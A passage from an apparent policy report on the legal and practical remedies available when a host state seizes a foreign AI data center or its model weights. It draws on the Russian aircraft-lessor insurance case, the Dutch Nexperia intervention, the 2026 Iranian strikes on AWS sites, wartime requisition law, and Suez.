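ICSID's members must enforce the monetary part of its awards as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. If a tribunal ordered the UAE to delete a model, a court in London or New York would have no duty under the ICSID convention to enforce the order. Enforcement of non-ICSID awards depends on the New York Convention of 1958, which lets courts refuse on several grounds, including public policy. All four hosts have joined it, although Hajjaji warns that enforcement within the UAE and Saudi Arabia varies. Saudi Arabia has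 notified ICSID that it reserves the right not to submit disputes about "acts of sovereignty", which could include a seizure.

The owner then has to find property that it can legally seize. State immunity generally protects embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves, so the owner can pursue mainly commercial assets. The UAE has a trillion dollars of investments in the United States, but much of it probably belongs to funds and companies that are legally separate from the government. US courts usually respect that separation, so the owner may not be able to seize those investments.

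Persistent creditors sometimes succeed. The British oil company Cairn won a $1.2 billion award against India in December 2020 in a dispute over a retroactive tax. The following year a French court let it freeze about 20 Indian government properties in Paris. India repealed the tax within weeks and later refunded about $1 billion. Spain has resisted for longer, in more than 50 cases over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counts a substantial majority of the awards in investors' favor, but Spain has left most of them unpaid. Investors with political-risk insurance may be paid sooner.

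## Two recent takings: leased aircraft in Russia and the chipmaker Nexperia

The largest recent test of insurance against government seizure began when Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Russian airlines were then flying several hundred jets owned by foreign leasing companies (lessors). *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English High Court's judgment on the lessors' insurance, describes 18 airlines that had leased about 355 aircraft from EU, British and American lessors and about 95 from other foreign lessors. Estimates at the time valued the foreign-leased aircraft in Russia at around $10 billion. A lessor is in much the same position as the owner of servers that a local company runs, because it holds the title while another company has the equipment and the staff who can operate it.

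### Two weeks to get the aircraft out

Western sanctions came before any Russian decree. On the day of the invasion, the United States restricted exports of aircraft and parts to Russia. The next day, the EU banned supplying them, including by lease, and gave lessors until March 28 to end existing contracts. The lessors therefore had to ask for their jets back, and Russia had a strong reason to keep them. S7, the country's second-largest airline, leased 78% of its fleet from companies in the sanctioning countries, and Ural Airlines leased 94%.

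On February 26 AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland. By the next day Russia's prosecutor general had warned that helping a foreign organization act against Russia's security could count as treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Lessors did best with aircraft that were already abroad or still making foreign trips. AerCap stopped one jet in Turkey but failed to hold two in the Dominican Republic, one of which it later recovered in Egypt. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE) recovered a jet that landed in Mexico City on March 8. Another DAE jet left for Hong Kong the same day but was back in Russia by March 10.

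By then the Russian authorities were acting to keep the jets in the country. On March 4 regional offices of the aviation agency began telling airlines to apply for Russian registration of their foreign jets. A day later the agency recommended that airlines stop most international flights because other countries might detain the aircraft. On March 10 the government banned the export of aircraft and aircraft equipment under Resolution 311. A law of March 14 then let airlines register jets in Russia while they were still on a foreign register, although the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, does not allow an aircraft to be registered in two countries at once.

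Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Billions up in the air* quotes Russia's transport minister as saying that the country had transferred almost 800 aircraft by March 22. That is more than the number of foreign-owned jets, presumably because Russian leasing companies had also registered many of their own jets abroad.

### Flying without the makers

Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support within days. Russian airlines stripped parked aircraft for parts and bought others through intermediaries, and Aeroflot sent one jet to Iran for repair. Reuters calculated from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as the UAE, Turkey and China.

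Jets with the newest engines were harder to keep flying than older models. In October 2024 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that about half of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, mainly because of their American-made engines. But most of the aircraft in the English case were still in Russia and carrying passengers in June 2025, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of London barristers' chambers.

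### Who paid the lessors

Some of the money came from Russia. In September 2023 AerCap accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five spare engines leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya. Other lessors made similar deals, with much of the funding coming from the Russian state. The deals also helped Russia, because an airline with undisputed title can fly a jet abroad with little fear that a creditor will have it arrested.

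The remaining dispute was between the lessors and their insurers. The English trial covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines with an insured value of over $4.5 billion, according to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). Each lessor had a "war risks" policy for losses caused by listed war risks and an "all risks" policy for any other loss. AerCap's list of war risks included confiscation, seizure, detention and requisition by any government.

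The two groups of insurers therefore argued about why the airlines had kept the aircraft. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had made a commercial decision, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the government had ordered them to keep the aircraft. On June 11, 2025, Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022. He found that Resolution 311 had caused the loss, as Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* explains, so the war-risks insurers were liable. He also held that US and EU sanctions did not prevent payment.

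AerCap sought roughly $2 billion under its all-risks policy but won just over $1 billion under its war-risks policy, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). The war-risks policy had a total limit of $1.2 billion.

On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeal let three of the war-risks insurers, Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb, appeal the ruling. One of their grounds is that there may have been no "total loss", according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal*. The aircraft still exist, and some might come back. The appeal appeared to be pending in early December. Lessors have also claimed under the Russian airlines' own policies. Stewarts, a London law firm, says that case is listed for trial under Russian law in late 2026.

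### Insurance for a data center

Ordinary property insurance would rarely help the owner of a seized data center, because it usually excludes war and confiscation. The owner would instead need political-risk insurance, which covers foreign investments against expropriation, political violence and limits on moving money out of the country. Private insurers sell it, as do public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency and the US International Development Finance Corporation.

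| Type of insurance | Does it cover seizure by a government? | Use to an AI company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property | Usually not | Fire, flood and accidental damage |
| Aviation war risks | Yes, up to a limit | None, since it covers only aircraft |
| Political risk | Yes, if the policy includes expropriation | Buildings, servers and sometimes contract rights |
| Cyber | Usually not | Some losses from remote intrusion, often excluding attacks by states |

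A data center is a fixed investment like a factory or a power station, so an insurer can write this cover for one. No published policy shows how an insurer would treat a frontier AI cluster, and the amount of cover needed may be a bigger obstacle than the policy wording. A limit like AerCap's $1.2 billion would pay for about a third of the $3.8 billion, 100 MW site in the earlier example, and 3% of the full gigawatt. Insurers are wary of large limits in one country because a single decree can cause every loss on the same day, as it did in Russia.

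Aviation war-risks insurers can typically withdraw cover at seven days' notice, so an owner can lose cover while relations are collapsing. Political-risk policies usually run for several years without that right, but the owner often has to wait six months or more after a seizure before it can claim. A chip with a five-year working life loses a tenth of its value in six months. Because servers lose value much faster than jets, their owner would also need to agree a declining value with the insurer in advance.

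These policies are a poor fit for model weights. AerCap's policy covered physical loss or damage, but a developer still has the original file after a host copies its weights. Political-risk insurance can cover an interest in a contract, such as a license to serve customers in the host country, but it would pay for the lost contract, not the lost secrecy. If the host copied the weights secretly, the owner might never file a claim because it would not know about the copying.

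### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The second case took place in a wealthy democracy at peace. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it in 2018, so the Netherlands is the host state and China is the home state.

American export rules helped start the dispute. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law for securing essential supplies. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls this the first use of the act since 1952.

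The order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for one year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future in Europe, but normal production could continue. The state used an emergency law to control the company without taking its shares or factories. Such control can be enough to stop an owner from moving anything out.

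At almost the same time, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the firm. In early October the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. It appointed a temporary director who held the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee.

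China retaliated on October 4 by halting exports of Nexperia's finished chips. About 70% of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers in Europe, Asia and North America warned that they were running out of chips. Honda shut a factory in Mexico that makes its HR-V, as AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reported, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers.

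Beijing eased the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. On November 19, fifty days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it and described the Chinese steps as a show of goodwill. But the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

### A company in two halves

Nexperia makes silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and its plants in Asia cut the wafers into chips and package them. After the court's intervention, the Chinese units stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, and headquarters stopped sending them wafers. Neither side could then make most of its usual products on its own.

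Nexperia has since removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective October 1, 2025, and reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its revenue without the Chinese units was $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about three-quarters of its average quarterly revenue in 2024, when the Chinese units were still included.

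The Chinese side has found local wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, quotes the Chinese side's top executive as saying that it went from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months. The head of Nexperia China was more cautious when he spoke to Yicai in September. He described the output of July and August as "risk production", an early stage before a process is fully proven, but expected the three main product lines to have an all-Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

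In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, seeking about 8 billion yuan (€1 billion), according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026). The Dongguan court later froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang Xuezheng for an estimated $2 billion.

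On November 11, 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Fines for disobedience could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court also confirmed that the court-appointed officials may look for new investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan, under which it would keep the Chinese business and outsiders would take control of the rest. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake and are not currently trying to split the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

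### Three accounts of the same events

The Dutch government says it acted because Zhang Xuezheng was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, which could have left Europe without Nexperia's chips in an emergency. It insists that the court case was completely separate and that it had no part in suspending him.

China's commerce ministry blames improper interference by the Dutch government in a company's affairs. In December 2025 it demanded that the Netherlands revoke the order altogether, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech May Seek USD8 Billion in Damages Over Nexperia Control Dispute*. Wingtech goes further, calling the plan to bring in new owners "expropriation" driven by discrimination against Chinese investors. It also contests the first court measures, which the judges imposed in a single day without hearing from the company, according to Just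 Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

Nexperia's European management says it went to court only to stop "severe mismanagement", including a personal conflict of interest. Zhang Xuezheng allegedly placed large orders with another company he owned (IO+, *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct*, 2026).

The court's findings so far support much of the case against him. In February 2026, after hearing both sides, it found signs that he had handled the conflict of interest carelessly, changed strategy without consulting colleagues, and restricted the European managers' powers. It ordered a full investigation, so these findings are not final. His own lawyer disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories under the name "Project Rainbow". That supports the Dutch fear of losing production, although the stated aim was to escape an American blacklist,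 not to move the factories to China.

### Parts, software and staff

The Russian case suggests that a host could keep a seized AI cluster running for longer than the hardware's makers expect. Middlemen can buy accelerators and network parts, just as they bought landing gear for the planes. But the Russian airlines had already flown these aircraft for years with their own pilots and mechanics. A host would have comparable experience only if a local company already ran the servers.

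Spare parts would also be scarcer for seized servers than for most seized aircraft. Airlines fly thousands of older Airbus and Boeing jets, which supports a large second-hand trade in parts. A rack of GB300s depends on a few suppliers and recent designs, so the grounded A320neos are a better comparison than the older jets. But a GPU failure usually loses only a few minutes of computing, while an engine failure can kill everyone on board, so a host can run a cluster in a condition that no airline would accept. The exception is tasks such as air defense, where a wrong answer or an outage is dangerous.

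Nexperia depended on its foreign plants more than Russia's airlines depended on Boeing. Both halves of the company had still largely found substitutes within about a year, because their chips are simple and other factories can make the wafers. A host that lost access to Nvidia would not find a comparable substitute that soon unless Chinese suppliers caught up.

### Moving the property out

Lessors recovered some aircraft because aircraft can be flown out of a country. Servers have to be shipped, so an owner with two weeks' warning would probably lose nearly all the hardware. Unlike a lessor, though, the owner could still delete the model weights to keep them from being seized.

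A seized aircraft is useful to an airline partly because it can fly abroad, but a foreign court may arrest it there. This risk gave Russia a reason to pay for clean title. A seized cluster can be used without leaving its building. Its owner could pursue customers who rent it from abroad, but a host that uses the computing power at home has much less reason to settle.

### Age and delay

Jets commonly fly for more than 20 years, so the aircraft were still valuable when the English court ruled, three years and three months after the loss. The two-year-old servers in the earlier example would have been past their working life after the same delay.

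That gives the owner of seized servers a better answer to the insurers' argument that the property might be returned, because getting back an obsolete chip is still close to a total loss. Nexperia is not a close parallel, because its value lies in factories, customer contracts and product designs that last for many years.

### What the home state can do in return

Russia kept the jets after Western governments had cut off its supply of aircraft parts, frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and closed their airspace. Returning the jets would not have ended those sanctions. In the earlier calculation, b was the chance that the host would suffer the home state's retaliation whatever it did. For Russia in March 2022, b was close to one, so the threat of further punishment could hardly deter it.

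The Netherlands still had normal trade with China, and it suspended its order within weeks of losing the chips. The Chinese measure worked fast because a Chinese plant handled most of the company's output, and because it hurt carmakers in countries that had no part in the decision, which gave their governments a reason to want the dispute over. By contrast, if the US stopped chip deliveries to a host like the UAE, the harm would fall mainly on the host. Fewer outsiders would push for a settlement, but keeping the measure in place would also do less damage to US diplomatic relations.

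China got the ministerial order suspended, but by then a court had taken control of the company, and the Dutch government could say it had no power to instruct the judges. A host state with independent courts can therefore concede to the home state while the owner still lacks control. The UAE or Saudi Arabia could make that defense less convincingly, because the home state would probably hold the ruler responsible for whatever the courts did.

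Wingtech is also seeking more than $8 billion from the Dutch state and has reportedly begun arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*. The double intervention may help the Dutch there as well, because the government can attribute much of the damage to the court, according to a lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

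### Copying what the company knows

An airline does not learn how to build an Airbus by possessing one. Russia had the aircraft and at least some of their technical records, but it still needed foreign parts. A state that seized readable model weights could exploit them much more easily than Russia could exploit the aircraft.

The Dutch government was trying to prevent copying, whereas a host that seized a frontier model would be trying to copy it. The order and the court's measures still could not take back the knowledge the Chinese units already had. Nexperia now accuses those units of building an independent supply chain that competes with it, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, and Wingtech denies the allegations. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported that a Dutch court has issued an injunction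 protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, but the injunction does not stop production in Dongguan.

Nexperia's Chinese units needed most of a year, experienced engineers and new suppliers to turn their knowledge into chips. A host state with readable weights and servers already running could start using a copied model the same day.

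## Armed force: the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers, wartime requisition and Suez

If a host state copies a model and starts running it the same day, it will be using the model long before a tribunal meets. The home state might therefore consider force, and so might a third state at war with the host. The 2026 war in the Gulf gave the first evidence of what an armed attack does to a commercial data center.

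### The strikes on Amazon

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at neighboring states. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage.

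Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers up to 100 kilometers apart. If one building fails, others take over, usually without customers noticing, as Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026) explains. The March strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, and people there lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by April, when a second zone there failed and the whole region went offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

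On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon declined to comment. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but there is no public evidence that it used these three sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may also have wanted the disruption itself, because people far from the front feel the war when their bank apps fail.

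Iran then widened its threats. On March 31 its Revolutionary Guards declared 18 US companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to the Asia Society. In April Iran's armed forces released a video captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", with a map of the Stargate UAE site, whose location was not yet public. Two informed sources later told Reuters that the map was accurate. US and Israeli forces had also reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to *In the Line of Fire* by Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown.

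On July 21, after a June peace agreement had broken down, the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell could not verify the claim (*Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). The Guards claimed another hit around July 24. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed it when Newsit reported the claim (*Φρουροί της Επανάστασης*, 2026). Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so any missiles may have hit buildings that were already out of use.

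In early December the conflict was still unresolved. The United States was blockading Iran by sea and had kept up occasional strikes, according to International Business Times UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened US-linked data centers across the region if Washington returned to full-scale attacks, and predicted that striking the data centers would crash the US economy (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). About six analysts consulted by CNN disagreed, expecting a sustained campaign to do serious harm to Gulf economies but little to the United States, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

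### What the owner could do

Amazon could do very little about the drones because its fences, guards and cameras keep out intruders, and air defense is the host state's job. The owner of a foreign data center therefore depends on protection from the same government that might seize it. The UAE is now considering interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete for the Stargate campus, and underground halls elsewhere. These defenses would protect the servers from Iran but also make it harder for the United States to attack a site that the UAE had seized.

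A strike can also give the host state access to the machines. The staff leave, the network connection may fail, and the state's firefighters and soldiers are the first people back inside. If the owner had encrypted the disks and kept the keys abroad, the files would stay unreadable, but the owner might never learn who had handled the drives.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

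Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these tests to the March strikes. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon is not enough to make a data center a military target, because the particular building has to serve the military. US rules generally require military data to stay in the United States or on American bases, so a commercial data center in Dubai is unlikely to hold secret files. It could more plausibly host AI models that support military operations, because they work faster when the servers are nearby. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian and has to settle the question before it fires, so an attack meant to find out what a data center does fails the test.

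The analysis also treats a data center as a target if it currently runs or updates a model for an army, but not just because it once trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere. An inference site with a military customer is thus more exposed than a site that has finished training.

Most large data centers serve many customers, and the prevailing view is that if part of a building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building does. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside when weighing civilian harm against military gain, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. All three count foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those that result when a hospital loses its systems, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working.

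Iran's state-run Mehr News Agency argues that a data center loses its civilian immunity once its computing power serves both the economy and military aims. This is close to the prevailing view of shared buildings, but Mehr does not show that any particular site serves the military. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, concludes more cautiously that commercial data centers supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. Just Security gives no final verdict on the March strikes because too few facts are public. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful, but Iran may have had information that it has not released.

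Under these rules, a host can turn a civilian data center into a lawful target by seizing it. If the Emirati armed forces took over a hall at Stargate UAE and used it to plan air defense, Iran could lawfully attack the hall. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites and to keep military work on separate machines, though they concede that separation is often impractical. Neither step would protect a site after the host's army had taken it over.

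### Requisition and angary

A state at war can use its emergency laws to requisition private property on its own soil, including buildings, vehicles and machines, whoever owns it. International law mainly requires it to pay foreign owners and not to single them out. Hickey and colleagues expect that a host at war might requisition a data center, suspend payments under its contracts or keep the owner's staff away from the site.

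The owner's remedies are the contract and investment treaty claims described earlier, though the treaty's security exception may defeat the treaty claim. Some treaties cover requisition directly. British ones commonly require the host state to provide restitution or adequate compensation if its forces requisition an investor's property, or destroy it when neither combat nor necessity required the destruction.

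Angary is an older and narrower power. It lets a state at war take or use neutrals' property within its reach, provided that it needs the property urgently and pays in full. States have used it mainly for ships. In March 1918 the United States took 87 Dutch merchant ships in its ports, while the Netherlands was neutral. Rulers once forced the crews to sail as well. The modern right covers only property, so a state could use it to take a cluster but not to make the foreign engineers run it.

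Angary does not fit most data centers well. It developed for property passing through, such as a ship in port, whereas servers installed for five years are more like ordinary local property. The owner's home state must also be neutral. In 2026 the United States was fighting Iran, so the UAE could not have treated an American company as a neutral. The doctrine would better suit a Swiss company's shipment of chips in transit through Dubai. In practice the host would owe compensation whether or not angary applied.

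### The Norwegian ships

How much the host must pay is harder to settle. The best-known award on wartime requisition, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), concerns buyers who had contracts for ships that American yards had not finished. Their position is close to that of an AI developer that rents its servers.

During the First World War, Norwegian buyers ordered ships from American yards. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and that August a government company, the Emergency Fleet Corporation, requisitioned every large steel ship under construction in the country. Norway, which was neutral, claimed compensation for its citizens after the war, and in June 1921 the two governments agreed to arbitration.

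The United States argued that it had taken only the ships, some of which the yards had barely started, and not the buyers' contracts. The tribunal held that it had taken the contracts too, because the order left the buyers with nothing they could enforce, and that a contract to buy a ship was property. The United States owed the buyers the fair value, at the time of the taking, of what they had lost. Ship prices had risen sharply since many of the buyers signed, so a contract at the old price could be worth much more than the money already paid under it.

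Norway had claimed $13 million, and the United States had offered about $2.5 million. The tribunal awarded about $12 million, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Requisitioning of Ships* (1922). The American arbitrator, Chandler Anderson, refused to attend the announcement and said in a letter, published by the U.S. Department of State, that his two colleagues had exceeded their authority. The United States paid in 1923 but refused to accept some of the reasoning as a statement of international law. A government that requisitioned servers today could quote those objections, although the United States paid nearly five times what it had offered.

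Suppose a developer has rented 35,000 chips for three more years at $2 per chip-hour, and a war pushes the market price up to $3. If the host requisitions the cluster, the developer loses a contract worth

35,000 × 8,760 × 3 × ($3 − $2) ≈ $920 million

before discounting, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Had it paid three months' rent in advance, a refund would come to only $153 million. The prices are illustrative, but the gap between the two sums resembles the one in the Norwegian case. If the market price had fallen below $2 instead, the contract would have no value above the refund.

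The developer first needs a contract on which to base a claim. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. If that is still true and no other agreement gives OpenAI a right to the computing power, OpenAI would lose little that a tribunal could value in a requisition of the halls now.

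Requisition law also assumes that the state can return the property when the emergency ends. A host can return servers, or pay rent for the months it used them. But it can keep a copy of model weights when it returns the drive that held them, and no requisition rule sets what it would then owe.

### An occupying army

If an invader occupies the territory, it has fewer rights over private property than the government it replaced. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which bind all states as customary law, set out the limits:

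- **Article 46** requires the occupier to respect private property and forbids it to confiscate any.
- **Article 52** lets it requisition goods and services from towns and inhabitants, but only for the needs of the occupying army and in proportion to local resources. It must pay in cash if possible, and otherwise give a receipt and pay soon afterwards.
- **Article 53** lets it seize certain private property outright. This covers equipment for transmitting news or transporting people and goods, stores of arms, and "all kinds of munitions of war". The occupier must return the property and settle compensation when peace comes.

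An occupier would prefer Article 53, because it could then use the servers for the wider war instead of only for its garrison, and pay years later. Routers and network switches probably qualify as means of transmitting news, since armies have long treated telephone and radio equipment that way. AI accelerators fit less well because they mostly calculate. If they qualified because their results are later sent to a user, almost any modern machine would too.

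The occupier might instead call the chips munitions of war. In a 1956 case about oil fields that Japan had seized from Dutch companies in the Second World War, a Singapore court held that crude oil in the ground was not a munition of war, because it needed extraction and refining before an army could use it. An empty server is similar, since it needs software and a model before it has any military use. A cluster already running a targeting system for the enemy's air force is a much stronger candidate. Whether Article 53 covers a server may therefore depend on how it was being used when the army arrived.

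The occupied state's own property gets less protection. The occupier can take the state's movable property without payment if it is useful for military operations. If the UAE's government owned the chips at Stargate UAE, an invader could take them as war booty or under this rule. If G42 owned them, lawyers would argue about whether the company, which the president's brother controls, was part of the state.

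The 1907 Hague drafters did not foresee property that someone can take by copying. The owner's best argument would be that copying a secret model violates Article 46's ban on confiscating private property, because the model loses much of its value once the enemy has it. An occupier might also press the local manager to sign a license. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal convicted managers of the German chemical company IG Farben of plunder, partly for acquiring factories in occupied countries through contracts that the owners had signed under pressure. A license signed under similar pressure would be no better a defense.

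| Who takes the servers | Legal basis | Main condition | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host state, at war | Its own emergency law | No discrimination against foreigners | Compensation, or rent if it takes only the use |
| A belligerent, from a neutral owner | Angary | Urgent need | Full compensation |
| An occupying army, for its own needs | Article 52 | In proportion to local resources | Cash, or a receipt and early payment |
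| An occupying army, for the wider war | Article 53 | The servers count as communications equipment or munitions | Return and compensation at the peace |

### Suez

Britain and France once used force to try to reverse a seizure. On July 26, 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company, which ran the canal from headquarters in Paris. The British government owned 44% of the shares. Egyptian officials occupied the company's offices in Egypt while Nasser was still announcing the decision on the radio. He promised to pay shareholders the previous closing price on the Paris stock exchange.

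Britain, France and the United States froze Egyptian assets. In September most of the Suez Canal Company's foreign pilots walked out. Egypt hired replacements and kept the ships moving, though many people in London and Paris had expected traffic to stop. A host that seized a cluster would likewise have to replace the foreign engineers who left, but it would also need spare parts and software.

Israel invaded Egypt on October 29, 1956, under a secret plan with Britain and France, which began bombing two days later and landed troops in early November. Egypt sank ships in the canal and closed it for about five months. The UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. The United States refused to support the rapidly falling pound, and Britain stopped the operation on November 6. British and French troops had left by Christmas, and Israel withdrew in March 1957.

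In July 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the canal company's shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds in installments, and the company kept its assets abroad. The settlement was negotiated, and the frozen assets gave Egypt a reason to accept it. The invasion had closed a canal that was working under Egyptian management, and Egypt still has the canal. Pressure from the United States, Britain's closest ally, did more than Egypt did to end the campaign. The United States is less likely to be stopped that way, because no ally could put the same pressure on it.

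### Force to recover property

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. A state may use force with the Security Council's authorization or, under Article 51, in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Police who enter a data center in their own country have not carried out an armed attack on the company's home state, even if they force their way in and breach contracts and treaties. Most governments and lawyers therefore recognize no right to recover property by force.

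In 1956, British officials disagreed about whether Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal gave Britain legal grounds to invade. Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, thought that self-defense could extend to protecting British nationals and a vital international waterway. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, believed that the nationalization gave Britain no such grounds. Later practice has mostly followed Fitzmaurice's view.

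The International Court of Justice had already rejected a more modest form of self-help. In 1946 mines damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's consent, saying it needed the mines as evidence. In 1949 the court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, though it also found Albania responsible for the explosions. A home state that sent soldiers to collect stolen drives as evidence would face the same objection.

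Some governments claim a right to rescue their citizens from danger abroad, as Israel did at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976. If the host state was holding engineers at gunpoint, their home state could use that argument to get them out, but it would not justify taking the servers. A coup could provide a better legal basis, because the ousted government, if it still had international recognition, could invite foreign troops to retake the site.

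### If the weights were dangerous

The home state would have a stronger case if the model itself were a threat. For example, if the host had obtained weights that could find and exploit flaws in foreign power grids, the home state could argue that it was preventing an attack and that the value of the property was irrelevant.

States that accept self-defense before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. The classic wording comes from US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote about Britain's 1837 raid on the steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Possessing a dangerous capability does not meet that standard. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying it would produce nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

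The home state would have a stronger case for using force if the host had already used the model in an attack that caused deaths or physical destruction, or was about to. Many governments accept that a cyberattack with effects like those of bombs can count as an armed attack. But outsiders could rarely prove that a host planned such an attack, because it could say it wanted the model to defend its own networks.

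Force must also be necessary, which means it must be able to end the danger. If the host has already copied the weights to other sites, bombing the first site would not do that. The argument for force is strongest before the host has made a copy, and it may make one within half an hour of getting access. The Security Council could authorize force without waiting for an attack, but it could not act that quickly, and any permanent member could veto the authorization.

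### Countermeasures

A home state has several lawful ways to respond without force. It can do anything unfriendly that breaks no obligation, such as withdrawing its ambassador, refusing visas or stopping chip deliveries. It can also take countermeasures, acts that would normally break international law but that become lawful because they respond to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001:

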